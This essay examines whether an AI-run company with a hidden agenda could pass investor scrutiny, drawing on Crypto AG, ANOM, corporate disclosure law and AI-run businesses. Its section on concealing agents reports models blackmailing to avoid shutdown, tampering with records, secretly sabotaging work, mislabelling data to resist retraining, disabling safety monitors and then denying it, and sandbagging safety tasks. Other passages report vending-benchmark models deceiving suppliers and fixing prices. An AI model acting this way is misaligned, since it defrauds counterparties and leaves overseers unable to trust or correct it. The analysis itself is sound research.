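A hidden agenda may make a company less likely to pass investor scrutiny. An AI that diverts money leaves less for the business, and a founder who knows about the agenda may come across badly in interviews. If only 40% of the hidden-agenda companies pass, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 and their share of the funded sound companies falls from 3.3% to 2.2%, so passing is slight evidence that a company has no hidden agenda.

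The agenda may instead help the business pass. An AI that wants the money for something ten years away may be more patient than an honest manager, and one that expects due diligence may prepare for it better than an honest founder who hasn't organized the files because there is nothing to hide. If 90% of such AIs pass, the share rises to 4.9%, and unusually smooth due diligence is a slight reason for worry. Nobody has data on which effect is larger.

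Many checks that each reveal little about a company's aims could together provide real evidence, but only if the checks are independent. If twenty independent checks each pass a hidden-agenda company 95% as often as an honest one, the likelihood ratio for passing all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Most of the checks investors make are not independent, because they are different ways of testing whether the business is sound.

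Time could help in the same way. If an AI with a hidden agenda had a 10% chance of giving itself away each year, five years without incident would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.59. But an AI waiting for a treacherous turn might have almost no chance of giving itself away until the day it acts, in which case investors would learn almost nothing from five years without incident, or even fifteen. Investors could also distinguish the two kinds of company with tests that each would pass at a different rate.

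### Crypto AG

Some companies have had loyal customers, healthy profits and a concealed purpose. The best documented is Crypto AG, a Swiss firm whose cipher machines governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for 25 million Swiss francs, or about $7 million. The agencies then had the firm sell many of its customers machines with weakened ciphers, so that the agencies could read those customers' messages.

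Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two people who advised the journalists investigating the case, describes Crypto AG as a thriving business. Sales more than tripled by 1975, the firm became the preferred supplier for 80–90% of the world market, and by about 1980 it had some $20 million in cash. The BND used much of its share to pay for other operations. The firm also served its concealed purpose well. By 1977 the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, was reading about 57% of the encrypted messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG.

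The new owners hid their identity by holding bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper, in a Liechtenstein entity that owned the firm. The law firm that had set up the entity thought the owner was a German trust company. The trust company thought it was acting for the German government's property agency. Neither knew the CIA was involved. If anyone kept asking who owned the firm, Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on its products, was ready to pose as the owner.

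They deceived the customers and most of the staff. According to *Operation RUBICON* (2023), an article about Swiss neutrality, more than 120 states received manipulated machines. Engineers at the firm would design a strong cipher, and management would then tell them to replace it with a weaker one from outside. Several of the engineers became suspicious.

They weren't the only ones, and the warnings went on for decades:

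- By 1976, Italy and Egypt had found a weakness in one of the machines and demanded an explanation. The firm fitted better ciphers, which the NSA could still break with more computing power.
- In 1977 the firm's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that it belonged to American and German intelligence. According to the GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, government specialists examined a machine and concluded in 1983 that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.
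- After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina discovered that its enemies had been reading its messages. The firm's mathematician, who knew the secret, blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying.
- In 1992, Iran jailed one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on spying charges. After his release the firm fired him, and he went to the press.

Bühler's accusations led to the most serious attempt to find the owners. In 1994, Swiss police questioned him and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers, only two of whom could report any manipulation of the machines. The police traced the ownership to a Liechtenstein foundation with German money in it, but closed their inquiry in 1995 without identifying the owners. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known who they were since the autumn of 1993. The GPDel found that it had told the police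 it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the firm.

The *Baltimore Sun* printed much of the story in December 1995. The chief executive said disgruntled employees had invented it, and the firm went on selling for another two decades. The full account came out in February 2020, after almost fifty years, through a joint investigation by the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television, which DW summarised. The journalists had obtained an internal history written by American intelligence. By then the firm had broken up, and the CIA had been out of the business for about two years.

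Crypto AG's sales and profits revealed nothing about its purpose, but the weaknesses in its ciphers were evidence of it. A firm owned by spies is more likely to sell weak ciphers than an honest firm is. Honest firms also make mistakes, so each weakness discovered was only partial evidence, and each time the firm offered an innocent explanation and a repair. The dental company's customers might not have even partial evidence, because its AI could pursue a hidden agenda without putting any flaw in the software.

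The firm had its first year without a profit in 1987, and by the mid-1990s it was struggling to survive while the CIA looked for ways to put money in without attracting attention. An owner who keeps paying for a failing business gives people reason to ask what else the business is for. A profit explains why the owner keeps the business, so a hidden purpose is easier to conceal in a company that makes money.

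### ANOM

The FBI ran a smaller business of the same kind, ANOM, from 2018 to 2021. ANOM sold phones with an encrypted messaging app to criminals, who paid about $1,700 for six months of service in the United States, according to Courthouse News. The FBI read the messages they sent. American University's *Operation Trojan Shield* reports totals of more than 12,000 phones, over 300 criminal organisations in more than 100 countries, and 27 million messages.

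These customers had every reason to be suspicious, yet their recommendations were ANOM's best advertisement. A Dutch police chief quoted in Criminal Legal News said that criminals recommended it to one another for its "absolute reliability". VOA (2021) reports that undercover agents gave an early device to Australia's most wanted fugitive, who unwittingly promoted it to his associates. Demand grew when police shut down a rival service, EncroChat, in 2020, and jumped after the FBI dismantled another, Sky Global, in March 2021. The distributors were really breaking the law, and the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, says that all eight extradited so far have pleaded guilty.

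The customers found out in June 2021 only because the police chose to end the secret, with more than 800 arrests in a week. This is the closer of the two cases to a treacherous turn, although here the public benefited. The phones worked as advertised, apart from sending copies of messages to the FBI, until their operators had more to gain by acting on what they had learned than by continuing to listen.

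### How far the comparison goes

Neither case shows outside investors being deceived about a business's aims, because neither business had outside shareholders while the operations ran. The intelligence services owned all of Crypto AG, and the FBI controlled ANOM.

Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur who took over Crypto AG's brand and international business in 2018, comes closest to being a deceived investor. Crypto Museum considers it possible that he didn't know about the CIA, and Zug4you's *Crypto successor company CyOne Security AG* (2020) reports an interview in which he called the revelations "shocking news". The Swiss government then refused to grant export licences during a criminal investigation. Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise* reports that his company announced it would lay off 83 of its 85 staff. The BBC had published allegations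 about Crypto AG's early dealings with American intelligence three years before the purchase, so a careful buyer could have asked about them. Linde bore the loss because he held the business when the secret came out, after the earlier owners had sold.

More importantly, humans ran both operations. Crypto AG's secret depended on executives, lawyers and a mathematician keeping quiet for decades, and it leaked through a former head of research, a salesman with a grievance, and whoever passed on the internal history. If an AI hid its agenda from its founder, no one around it would know the secret. But Crypto AG also had help that no dental software company could expect. NSA mathematicians repaired its ciphers when customers complained, and Swiss intelligence kept what it knew from the police.

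The two cases also don't show how common concealed purposes are, because companies that kept their secret are missing from any list of known cases. They do show that a company can have satisfied customers and rising sales while hiding a purpose those customers would have hated. This lasted three years in one case and several decades in the other.

### Reviews that ask about motive

Governments sometimes ask about a company's or buyer's aims when investors do not. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for national security risks. Under its rules, the threat from a buyer depends on the buyer's intent and capability to do harm. The rules define control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not anyone uses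 it.

A deal can therefore be commercially excellent and still fail. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr in two stages between 2016 and 2018. The committee worried about what a Chinese owner might do with users' personal data, and in 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell. Grindr was still a valuable business, and Kunlun sold it the following year for about $600 million.

CFIUS can do this because it exists to address harm to outsiders, which the investor's $21,400 does not include. It also looks for evidence that would distinguish a harmless buyer from a dangerous one, such as ties to a foreign government or past conduct, and American intelligence agencies assess the threat.

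Investigators can ask who controls a company and still not find out. The Swiss police tried to learn who controlled Crypto AG and had the power to question its directors, but they traced control only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. CFIUS would probably learn even less about the dental company, because it reviews foreign investors, and an American founder raising $10 million from an American fund would normally give it nothing to review.

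## AI systems that run businesses and deal with investors

In the example, the dental company's AI is assumed to run its business well. Since 2025, real AI systems have run office shops, vending machines, a café and parts of software companies, usually with people close by to help. Their record is evidence about whether an AI can run a lawful, profitable business and whether it hides things from people while doing so.

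### Project Vend

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025). Newer models ran the shop and could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before promising anything. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic doesn't give a total profit, but the sums were small. One internal message lists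 revenue of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both AIs ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A founder who used one copy of the dental company's AI to supervise another might benefit just as little.

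People still did a lot of the work. They approved purchases, delivered goods, stacked shelves and got the AIs out of bad deals. When the shop was about to agree to an onion futures contract, one employee had to explain that American law has banned them since 1958. Another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. These were innocent mistakes, but an investor's lawyers look for mistakes like them, so an AI has to know the law as well as try to follow it.

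Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on the AI shopkeeper than Anthropic's staff were. Futurism reports that the version in their newsroom started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs has since tried larger premises, with mixed results. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a Stockholm café where an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Four months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account of an Andon Labs shop with no customers and growing losses.

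A busy café can still lose money, and few of these accounts mention profit. One exception is Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which reports total sales of more than $14,000 across seven real vending machines and notes that these are not profits.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Running a real shop for a year is slow, and nobody can rerun it with a different model. Andon Labs therefore built a simulation, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. If it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

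By September 2026 the leading models were comfortably profitable. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, though the benchmark's makers estimate that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also records how three newer models behaved. Each played alone six times, then all three competed at the same location in four games.

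| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, competing | How it deceived suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Invented past prices and misrepresented agreed terms |

None of the three colluded with its competitors, but other models have. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an earlier contest in which models began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a made-up rival quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. The same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs in other business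 simulations at Andon Labs.

These models deceived suppliers to follow their instructions, which made the final bank balance the only measure of success. The lies raised that balance or were meant to, so they aren't evidence of a hidden agenda. If anything, the models were too loyal to the vending machine's owner.

This conduct counts against premise 4, that the company commits no fraud. A cheated supplier may sue, and price-fixing is a crime in the United States. Investors' lawyers who read the email archive of a company run like this would have many questions. The evidence here fits Todd's prediction of secret lawbreaking better than Arbel and colleagues' expectation of lawful A-corps, though the benchmark's published rules contain no mention of courts, which might deter lawbreaking.

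Honesty may also reduce profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no cases of the model using earlier models' deceptive or power-seeking tactics, though it still joined some price cartels. It also earned less than its predecessors. The pattern isn't consistent, because Claude Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still made less than Claude Opus 5. But if honest AIs do earn less, a patient AI with a hidden agenda would have to accept lower profits now in return for a clean record.

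### Start-ups that automate whole companies

Several start-ups now sell software that is supposed to run an entire company. They usually report revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. A company that took in $400,000 last month has a run rate of $4.8 million, even if it opened in the spring and spent $500,000 to get those sales.

The General Intelligence Company makes one such product, Cofounder. Bowden (2025), in *The General Intelligence Company Raises $8.7M to Fully Automate Businesses*, reports that the company wanted to demonstrate by 2026 a software company run entirely by agents. With Cofounder 3, a later version, two of seven companies earned revenue within two weeks. Many human founders would be pleased with that, but a first sale can be very small and doesn't show that the company earned more than its agents cost to run.

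In July 2026 Skyfall AI announced that it would buy a small software or online retail company that already works, for up to $1 million, and let its AI run it. A scheduling company with several hundred dental clinics as customers, for example, would suit Skyfall very well. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) lists pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations among the AI's duties. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

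Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue in six months. It could hit this target and still make the company worse off. If the AI spent $200,000 on advertising that brought in $150,000 of new sales, revenue would rise by $150,000, but the company would be at least $50,000 poorer. Skyfall has promised to publish what happens, including failures, which could produce the best public evidence so far. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall had earlier tested its system on the video game *RollerCoaster Tycoon*.

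Naïve sells infrastructure to customers who bring their own AI agents. It gives those agents email accounts, phone numbers, computing, payment links and a way to register an American company. SiliconANGLE's *Naïve bags $28.5M in funding* (2026) reports that Nexus Venture Partners led its Series A round in August 2026. Naïve says it has more than 30,000 developers as customers and a run rate in the low double-digit millions of dollars. It doesn't report a profit, and it is unknown how many of its customers' companies are profitable.

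The owner of a company set up through Naïve still has to pass the identity checks and make the payments in person. Owners can also set budgets for their agents and decide which actions need approval. The human steps that remain at Naïve and Skyfall are mostly legal and financial, and a person acting as a front for an AI-run business would need to do little more than complete them. The documents that investors and banks look at first therefore carry a person's name, while software makes the decisions.

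Companies that sell AI systems to run businesses can increase their revenue even if none of those businesses does well. One company in the industry complains about this in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Revenue figures from Polsia, which builds and runs businesses for its subscribers, give the complaint some support. Warner, who interviewed Polsia's founder, found that most of the $1.4 million it had earned by then came from people paying to have their businesses run, while revenue from those businesses' own customers was "tiny".

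### How Polsia raised $30 million

Polsia, whose name is "AI slop" backwards, charges $49 a month for an AI that takes a subscriber's idea for a business, writes the software, advertises, answers customers and sends a report each morning. Its founder appears as Ben Broca in *Fortune* and as Ben Cera in nearly all other sources. In May 2026 Polsia announced that it had raised $30 million at a valuation of $250 million.

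The founder says the AI did most of the work of raising the money. Chowdhry's *Polsia* quotes him as saying that the AI handled the data room, briefed investors and handled the due diligence exchanges, and that he joined the final calls.

He described a larger role for himself in an interview with GTMnow, a venture firm's media outlet. He said he had emailed some investors himself, posted about the fundraising on Twitter and met a few people in person during it. He then picked investors to meet, mostly ones who knew his existing backers, and they did background checks on him. He also said he still had most of an earlier $1 million. He had a reason to play up the AI's part, since he said he had planned the exercise as a marketing stunt, which he thought would get people talking even if it raised no money.

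Information reached the investors in several ways:

- A public dashboard, which the founder says he and the AI built together, showed customer numbers and other statistics as they changed. It served as the data room.
- A chat window on the dashboard let investors ask the AI about matters such as how many customers stayed.
- The AI answered the investors' emails.
- The founder met the final candidates, who also checked his background and could talk to his earlier investors.

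Only the last of these gave investors much information that didn't come through the AI, and most of that information was about the founder. The investors may well have checked more than he mentioned. For example, Polsia's payments go through Stripe, so an investor could have asked for Stripe's own records.

According to a software-generated transcript of the interview, which turns "Polsia" into "Porsche", the founder said his AI emailed investors that the company was raising money at a $2 billion valuation. This alarmed them and made them tell others. The eventual valuation was an eighth of that. An opening price is not a false statement about the business, and the founder may have chosen the number himself, but an investor reading the email couldn't have known whether he or the software chose it.

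Polsia was probably not fully AI-run. The founder set prices, met customers and gave them his phone number. *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he also relied on an outside law firm and on engineers at other companies. Two months before the funding round, he put the run rate at $4.5 million, and Garfinkle told him that she is sceptical of revenue claims from AI start-ups. By May the run rate was approaching $10 million. He told GTMnow that he had been breaking even or losing money because the AI's work sometimes cost far more than subscribers paid for it. He said he had since found a much cheaper way to run it. The investors were paying for growth, and perhaps for later profits.

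### Lyzr's 130 investors

Lyzr, which sells AI agents to large companies, announced that an agent called Sam would answer investors' due diligence questions in its Series A round (Lyzr, 2025). One of its founders said that this cut a month of fundraising to two weeks, but also that the agent "helped start conversations, it didn't close them".

In 2026 Lyzr used an agent again, for a $100 million Series B at a valuation of about $500 million. Lyzr says the agent dealt with more than 130 investors, helped to draft dozens of investment memos and attracted about $400 million of interest. Expressing interest does not commit an investor to invest, and people took over from the agent before anyone committed money.

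The Next Web's *Lyzr used its own AI agent to help raise a $100mn round* described the round as on track, but named no lead investor, and nobody outside the company had confirmed the figures. Chowdhry (2026), in *Lyzr AI Raises $100 Million Series B*, later reported, on 11 July, that the round had closed. It remains unclear who led it. The two articles also name different agents, Agent Sam in one and SivaClaw in the other.

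A lead investor's name would help, because the lead usually checks most thoroughly. Newer accounts would also help. Lyzr reported about $1.5 million of annual recurring revenue in late 2025 and was aiming for $7 million by early 2026. A $500 million valuation is more than 300 times the first figure and about 70 times the second, so investors must have relied heavily on what they heard about the company's future.

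The investment memos are the strangest part, because a fund's own staff normally write them to argue to their partners for or against a deal. If Lyzr's agent helped to write memos of this kind, the company drafted part of the investors' own evaluation of it.

### Who answers the investor's questions

Nobody has accused Polsia or Lyzr of having a hidden agenda, and both advertised what their agents were doing. Whether a company must tell investors that they are dealing with an AI is a separate question. Companies have always supplied most of the evidence in due diligence.

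An AI that runs the whole company would do this more completely. In an ordinary start-up with thirty staff, different people keep the books, look after customers and answer the investor's questions, so the investor can learn something from inconsistencies in what they say. In the dental company, one system could do all of these jobs and fill the data room, and there might be no employee for the investor to question separately.

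An AI system that runs a business could influence investors without saying anything false. Suppose that 1,000 clinics signed up in January, 400 of them cancelled, and 100 of those later came back. The company kept 60% of these customers if returning clinics don't count and 70% if they do. An investor who gets the list of payments can work out both figures, but one who asks through a chat window gets only the figure the AI selects.

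Talking to 130 investors also gives the agent good practice. By the hundredth conversation, it has seen nearly every question investors ask and can tell which answers end the discussion. A human founder learns this too, but gets tired and forgets some of it.

One advantage for investors is that the AI's answers are in writing, unlike a founder's reassurances over lunch. Two funds could compare what the agent told each of them, or one fund could ask the same question in several ways on different days. If an answer turns out to be false, the investor has a copy. Lyzr's 130 investors could have learned a good deal about the agent by pooling their transcripts, though investors competing for the same deal seldom do this.

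Investors may also soon stop reading the transcripts. GTMnow's host mentioned an investor's forecast that first meetings would be between two AI agents by the end of 2026. The investors Hellmann and colleagues interviewed still want to meet the founder. If the forecast is right, that meeting would be the main part of due diligence in which no software chose the words, but a founder who doesn't know about a problem can't reveal it there.

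### AI agents that conceal things

Direct evidence that AI agents hide things from the people they work for comes mostly from simulations. In a 2025 set called "agentic misalignment", researchers at Anthropic put models from several developers in fictional workplaces. Some of the models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down or took part in corporate espionage. This shows that a model can act against the people in charge when it has a motive and an opportunity. But the researchers wrote the threat of shutdown into the story, so the results don't show that the models already had a plan. Anthropic has since reported much better behaviour on the original blackmail tests.

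*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, includes a case about investors. A fictional founder is closing his start-up and has paid himself $35,000 that the investors don't know about. He asks an AI agent on his laptop to tell them how much money is left to share out. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When one of them said the number looked low, the model drafted a reply that left out the payment, and it later removed the payment from the company's records. It refused only when the founder asked it to invent the board's approval.

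The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted how often the model tampered with records. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors, against the founder's instructions.

This is concealment on the founder's behalf, so it mostly concerns founders who know about it. The AI may help such a founder, or it may write to the investors instead. This is little evidence of how an AI with its own aims would behave, except that it shows some models will mislead investors just because they are asked to.

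Another scenario is closer to the company argument because the model acted on its own objections. While working on a fictional research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with an experiment its team had decided to run. In 11 of 20 runs, it secretly interfered with the work and let the team believe everything was normal. In eight more, it interfered openly. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, and another did so once. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it may behave differently in real use.

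These aims arose from the immediate situation. The model read about an experiment, objected to it and acted, all within one session. The dental company's AI would need an aim that lasted through years of unrelated work on prices and appointments, and probably through several replacements of the model.

The best evidence of a more general preference comes from a simpler test by the same researchers. They asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on moral grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", and the models were told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such behaviour away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would lead to the behaviour being trained away, it gave the wrong label only 3% of the time. It apparently gave false answers to protect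 behaviour it preferred, and other Claude models showed similar preferences. Models from other developers did this much less, but the researchers had picked subjects on which Claude models have preferences.

A preference that comes from training is present in every copy of a model, so it doesn't depend on one agent remembering a secret, which gives some support to the idea of a lasting aim. But wanting future models to keep their scruples is very different from building a company over ten years in order to do something else with it. Clearer instructions also sharply reduced the false labels, and many of the models then declined to give a label at all. The result should still worry investors who use AI to examine AI-run companies, since the AI may prefer a particular outcome.

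There is less evidence from outside simulations, but it is harder to dismiss. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent with a hidden agenda would make a false denial, but so would an agent that had learned that admitting a mistake has bad consequences.

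A later OpenAI finding might be more informative about persistence. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), which consists of AI-written summaries and deserves some caution, reports that the model completed 40% fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research than when they were presented as work on AI capabilities. It made up obstacles and dropped solutions that worked, without setting off the monitors that read its reasoning. If that is right, a model can do one kind of work worse than another across many tasks without disclosing it. OpenAI could detect this because it had two versions of the same work to compare, while an investor has only one dental company to examine.

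None of these agents is known to have kept a private aim for years while doing its job well. Tests that last an afternoon would be unlikely to reveal one that did, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini admitted what it had done once the project's leader asked specific questions, while OpenAI's agent lied when questioned. An investor who asked the dental company's AI what it wanted the money for might therefore hear the truth, and would at least have a written answer.

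## Whether the AI's control would have to be disclosed

Investors wouldn't have to depend on the AI's answers if the law made companies say who controls them. The dental company would have to tell the venture fund that an AI is in charge, and the fund would examine the company more closely. Clean accounts and good revenue would no longer be enough for a company with a hidden agenda to pass scrutiny.

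Two sets of rules might force a business to disclose that an AI controls it. Company law and ownership registers require companies to name the people in charge, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors about anything important.

### Directors have to be human

The dental company would almost certainly be a Delaware corporation, because American venture funds usually insist on one. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs its management. Each director must be "a natural person", so the AI can't sit on the board.

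The AI's control would hardly need to be disclosed. A company needs only one director, and its board can act without meeting if every member consents by email. A founder who is the only director can quickly approve a week of the AI's proposals, since the law doesn't prescribe how directors decide. The rules on officers, such as the chief executive, don't contain the words "natural person".

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, its employees and any other "person" whose expertise they reasonably trust. An AI may not count as a "person" under this rule. If it doesn't, a founder who approves its proposals without reading them has less protection when a shareholder sues. That gives the founder a reason to read the proposals, but not to tell investors that the AI wrote them.

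Some state legislators want to go further. Ohio's *House Bill 469*, still in committee in April 2026, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House includes the same ban on holding those positions. The dental company could probably comply with either bill without changing anything, because its AI has no title.

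### Companies with no humans in them

The rules are looser for limited liability companies (LLCs), whose members can write most of their own rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how to put software in complete control of one:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has it adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software decides.
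3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, sign contracts and sue, so the software gets what Bayern calls a very close surrogate of legal personhood. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objected that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left. To address this, Bayern has a variant in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but neither has a human member. Only one state has to allow this, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that chartered it.

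In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) builds on Bayern's analysis and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that governments can't tell which companies algorithms control. American states are especially bad at identifying these companies. Arbel and colleagues point out that founders of an LLC in Delaware or Wyoming need to give the state little more than the name of a registered agent, who accepts legal papers for the company.

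LoPucki expects AI-run companies to do best in crime, because software has no body to arrest or imprison. The argument that a profitable AI-run business might pass investor scrutiny assumes an AI that tries to keep a clean record. Both kinds of AI could exist, but investors are much more likely to catch the criminal kind.

A company with no humans in it would struggle to raise $10 million, since a venture fund wants a board and somebody to sue. But it could own shares in a company that humans appear to run. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* describes VITAL, an algorithm that supposedly had a vote on a company's board. People mostly regarded this as a gimmick because humans made the real decisions. The paper argues that when an LLC acts only as its algorithm decides, "the humans have become the gimmick," which also describes a founder who is only a front.

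### Forms and registers

A private American company that sells shares to a venture fund usually files a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days. The form lists the company's directors, executive officers and promoters, and anyone can read it online. The SEC counts any person who makes policy for the company as an executive officer, whatever their title. The dental company's AI makes policy, but a "person" in securities law is an individual, an organisation or a government, so a form that lists only the founder is accurate.

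Beneficial-ownership rules look past job titles. A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the register. In late 2026 the rules vary a good deal:

| Place | Whom a company must identify | Who can see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody, if the company is American | Nobody |
| United Kingdom | People with more than 25% of the shares or votes, power to appoint most of the board, or other significant influence or control | Everyone |
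| European Union | People who own more than 25% or control the company by other means, or its senior managers if there are no such people | Authorities, banks and others with a legitimate interest |

The U.S. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, and reporting began in 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. FinCEN later made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The rule took effect on 14 August, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report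 their foreign owners.

Venture funds could never search that database, so they have lost little directly. But a founder fronting for someone else no longer has to lie to the federal government to hide it, and that lie could have been easier to prosecute than anything the founder told investors.

Britain has been getting stricter about identifying who controls companies. New directors and controllers have had to verify their identities since November 2025, and existing ones had a year to do the same. Official guidance counts a person as having significant influence if the main shareholders always or almost always follow that person's recommendations. British law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions the directors are accustomed to obeying. The dental company's AI would fit both descriptions if it were human.

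Under the European fallback, a company that can find no human owner or controller gives the names of its senior managers. A company that software really controls could therefore file the same form as one whose shares belong to thousands of small investors.

So a form can be truthful without mentioning the AI anywhere. If the founder owns most of the shares, the form should name the founder, whether or not the founder knows about a hidden agenda. The forms are useful against a front who conceals another human, as the lawyers and trust companies around Crypto AG did, but if only an AI is behind the front, no human is missing from the form.

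### Silence, lies and half-truths

Securities law reaches further, because it covers whatever a company tells investors and applies to private companies as well as listed ones. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, forbids untrue statements of material fact when shares are sold. It also forbids omitting a material fact if that makes what the seller did say misleading.

A material fact is one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Supreme Court set this test in *TSC v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder votes. An omitted fact is material if it would very likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. The Court applied the test to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had falsely denied being in merger talks. It told judges to weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against how much the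 event would matter.

The fact that an AI makes the decisions looks material on this test. Nearly half of the investment firms Gompers and colleagues surveyed called the management team the most important factor, and a fund that thinks it is backing a talented founder when it is backing software has misjudged the team. Prosecutors have already treated the reverse, presenting human work as AI, as fraud. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with deceiving investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that he had claimed AI was making purchases that contractors in the Philippines were completing by hand.

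A founder could argue that investors now expect start-ups to use AI for nearly everything, so disclosing one more use would barely change the total mix of information. That defence is decent for an AI that drafts emails but weak for one that nobody has overruled in three years.

A hidden agenda is harder to classify because its probability depends on what the founder knows. If about 2% of funded companies have one, as in the invented example of a thousand applicants, it is a remote risk for a founder with no particular suspicion, of the kind companies disclose in a sentence. For a founder who knows about the agenda, the probability is close to 100% and the fact is plainly material.

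But sellers don't have to volunteer every material fact. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors sued a company that stored fuel oil for not discussing a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for its tanks. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. The Court compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

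Suppose an AI-run dental company's pitch covers the product, the revenue and the market, but doesn't mention who makes the decisions. That omission is probably lawful. If a slide adds that the founder "leads pricing and product", that claim is false or close to it. The statement "We use AI throughout the business" is true, but a court might still find it misleading because it leaves out that the AI runs the company.

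Fundraising involves so much talking that a founder who knows of the AI's agenda could hardly avoid crossing this line. The fund will certainly ask what the $10 million is for. "To reach 2,000 clinics" is a half-truth if the founder knows that the AI wants the clinics in order to pay for something else. Premise 4, that the company commits no fraud, is therefore very probably false if the founder knows of the agenda, however good the accounts are. Somebody still has to discover the fraud, though, and the accounts won't help with that.

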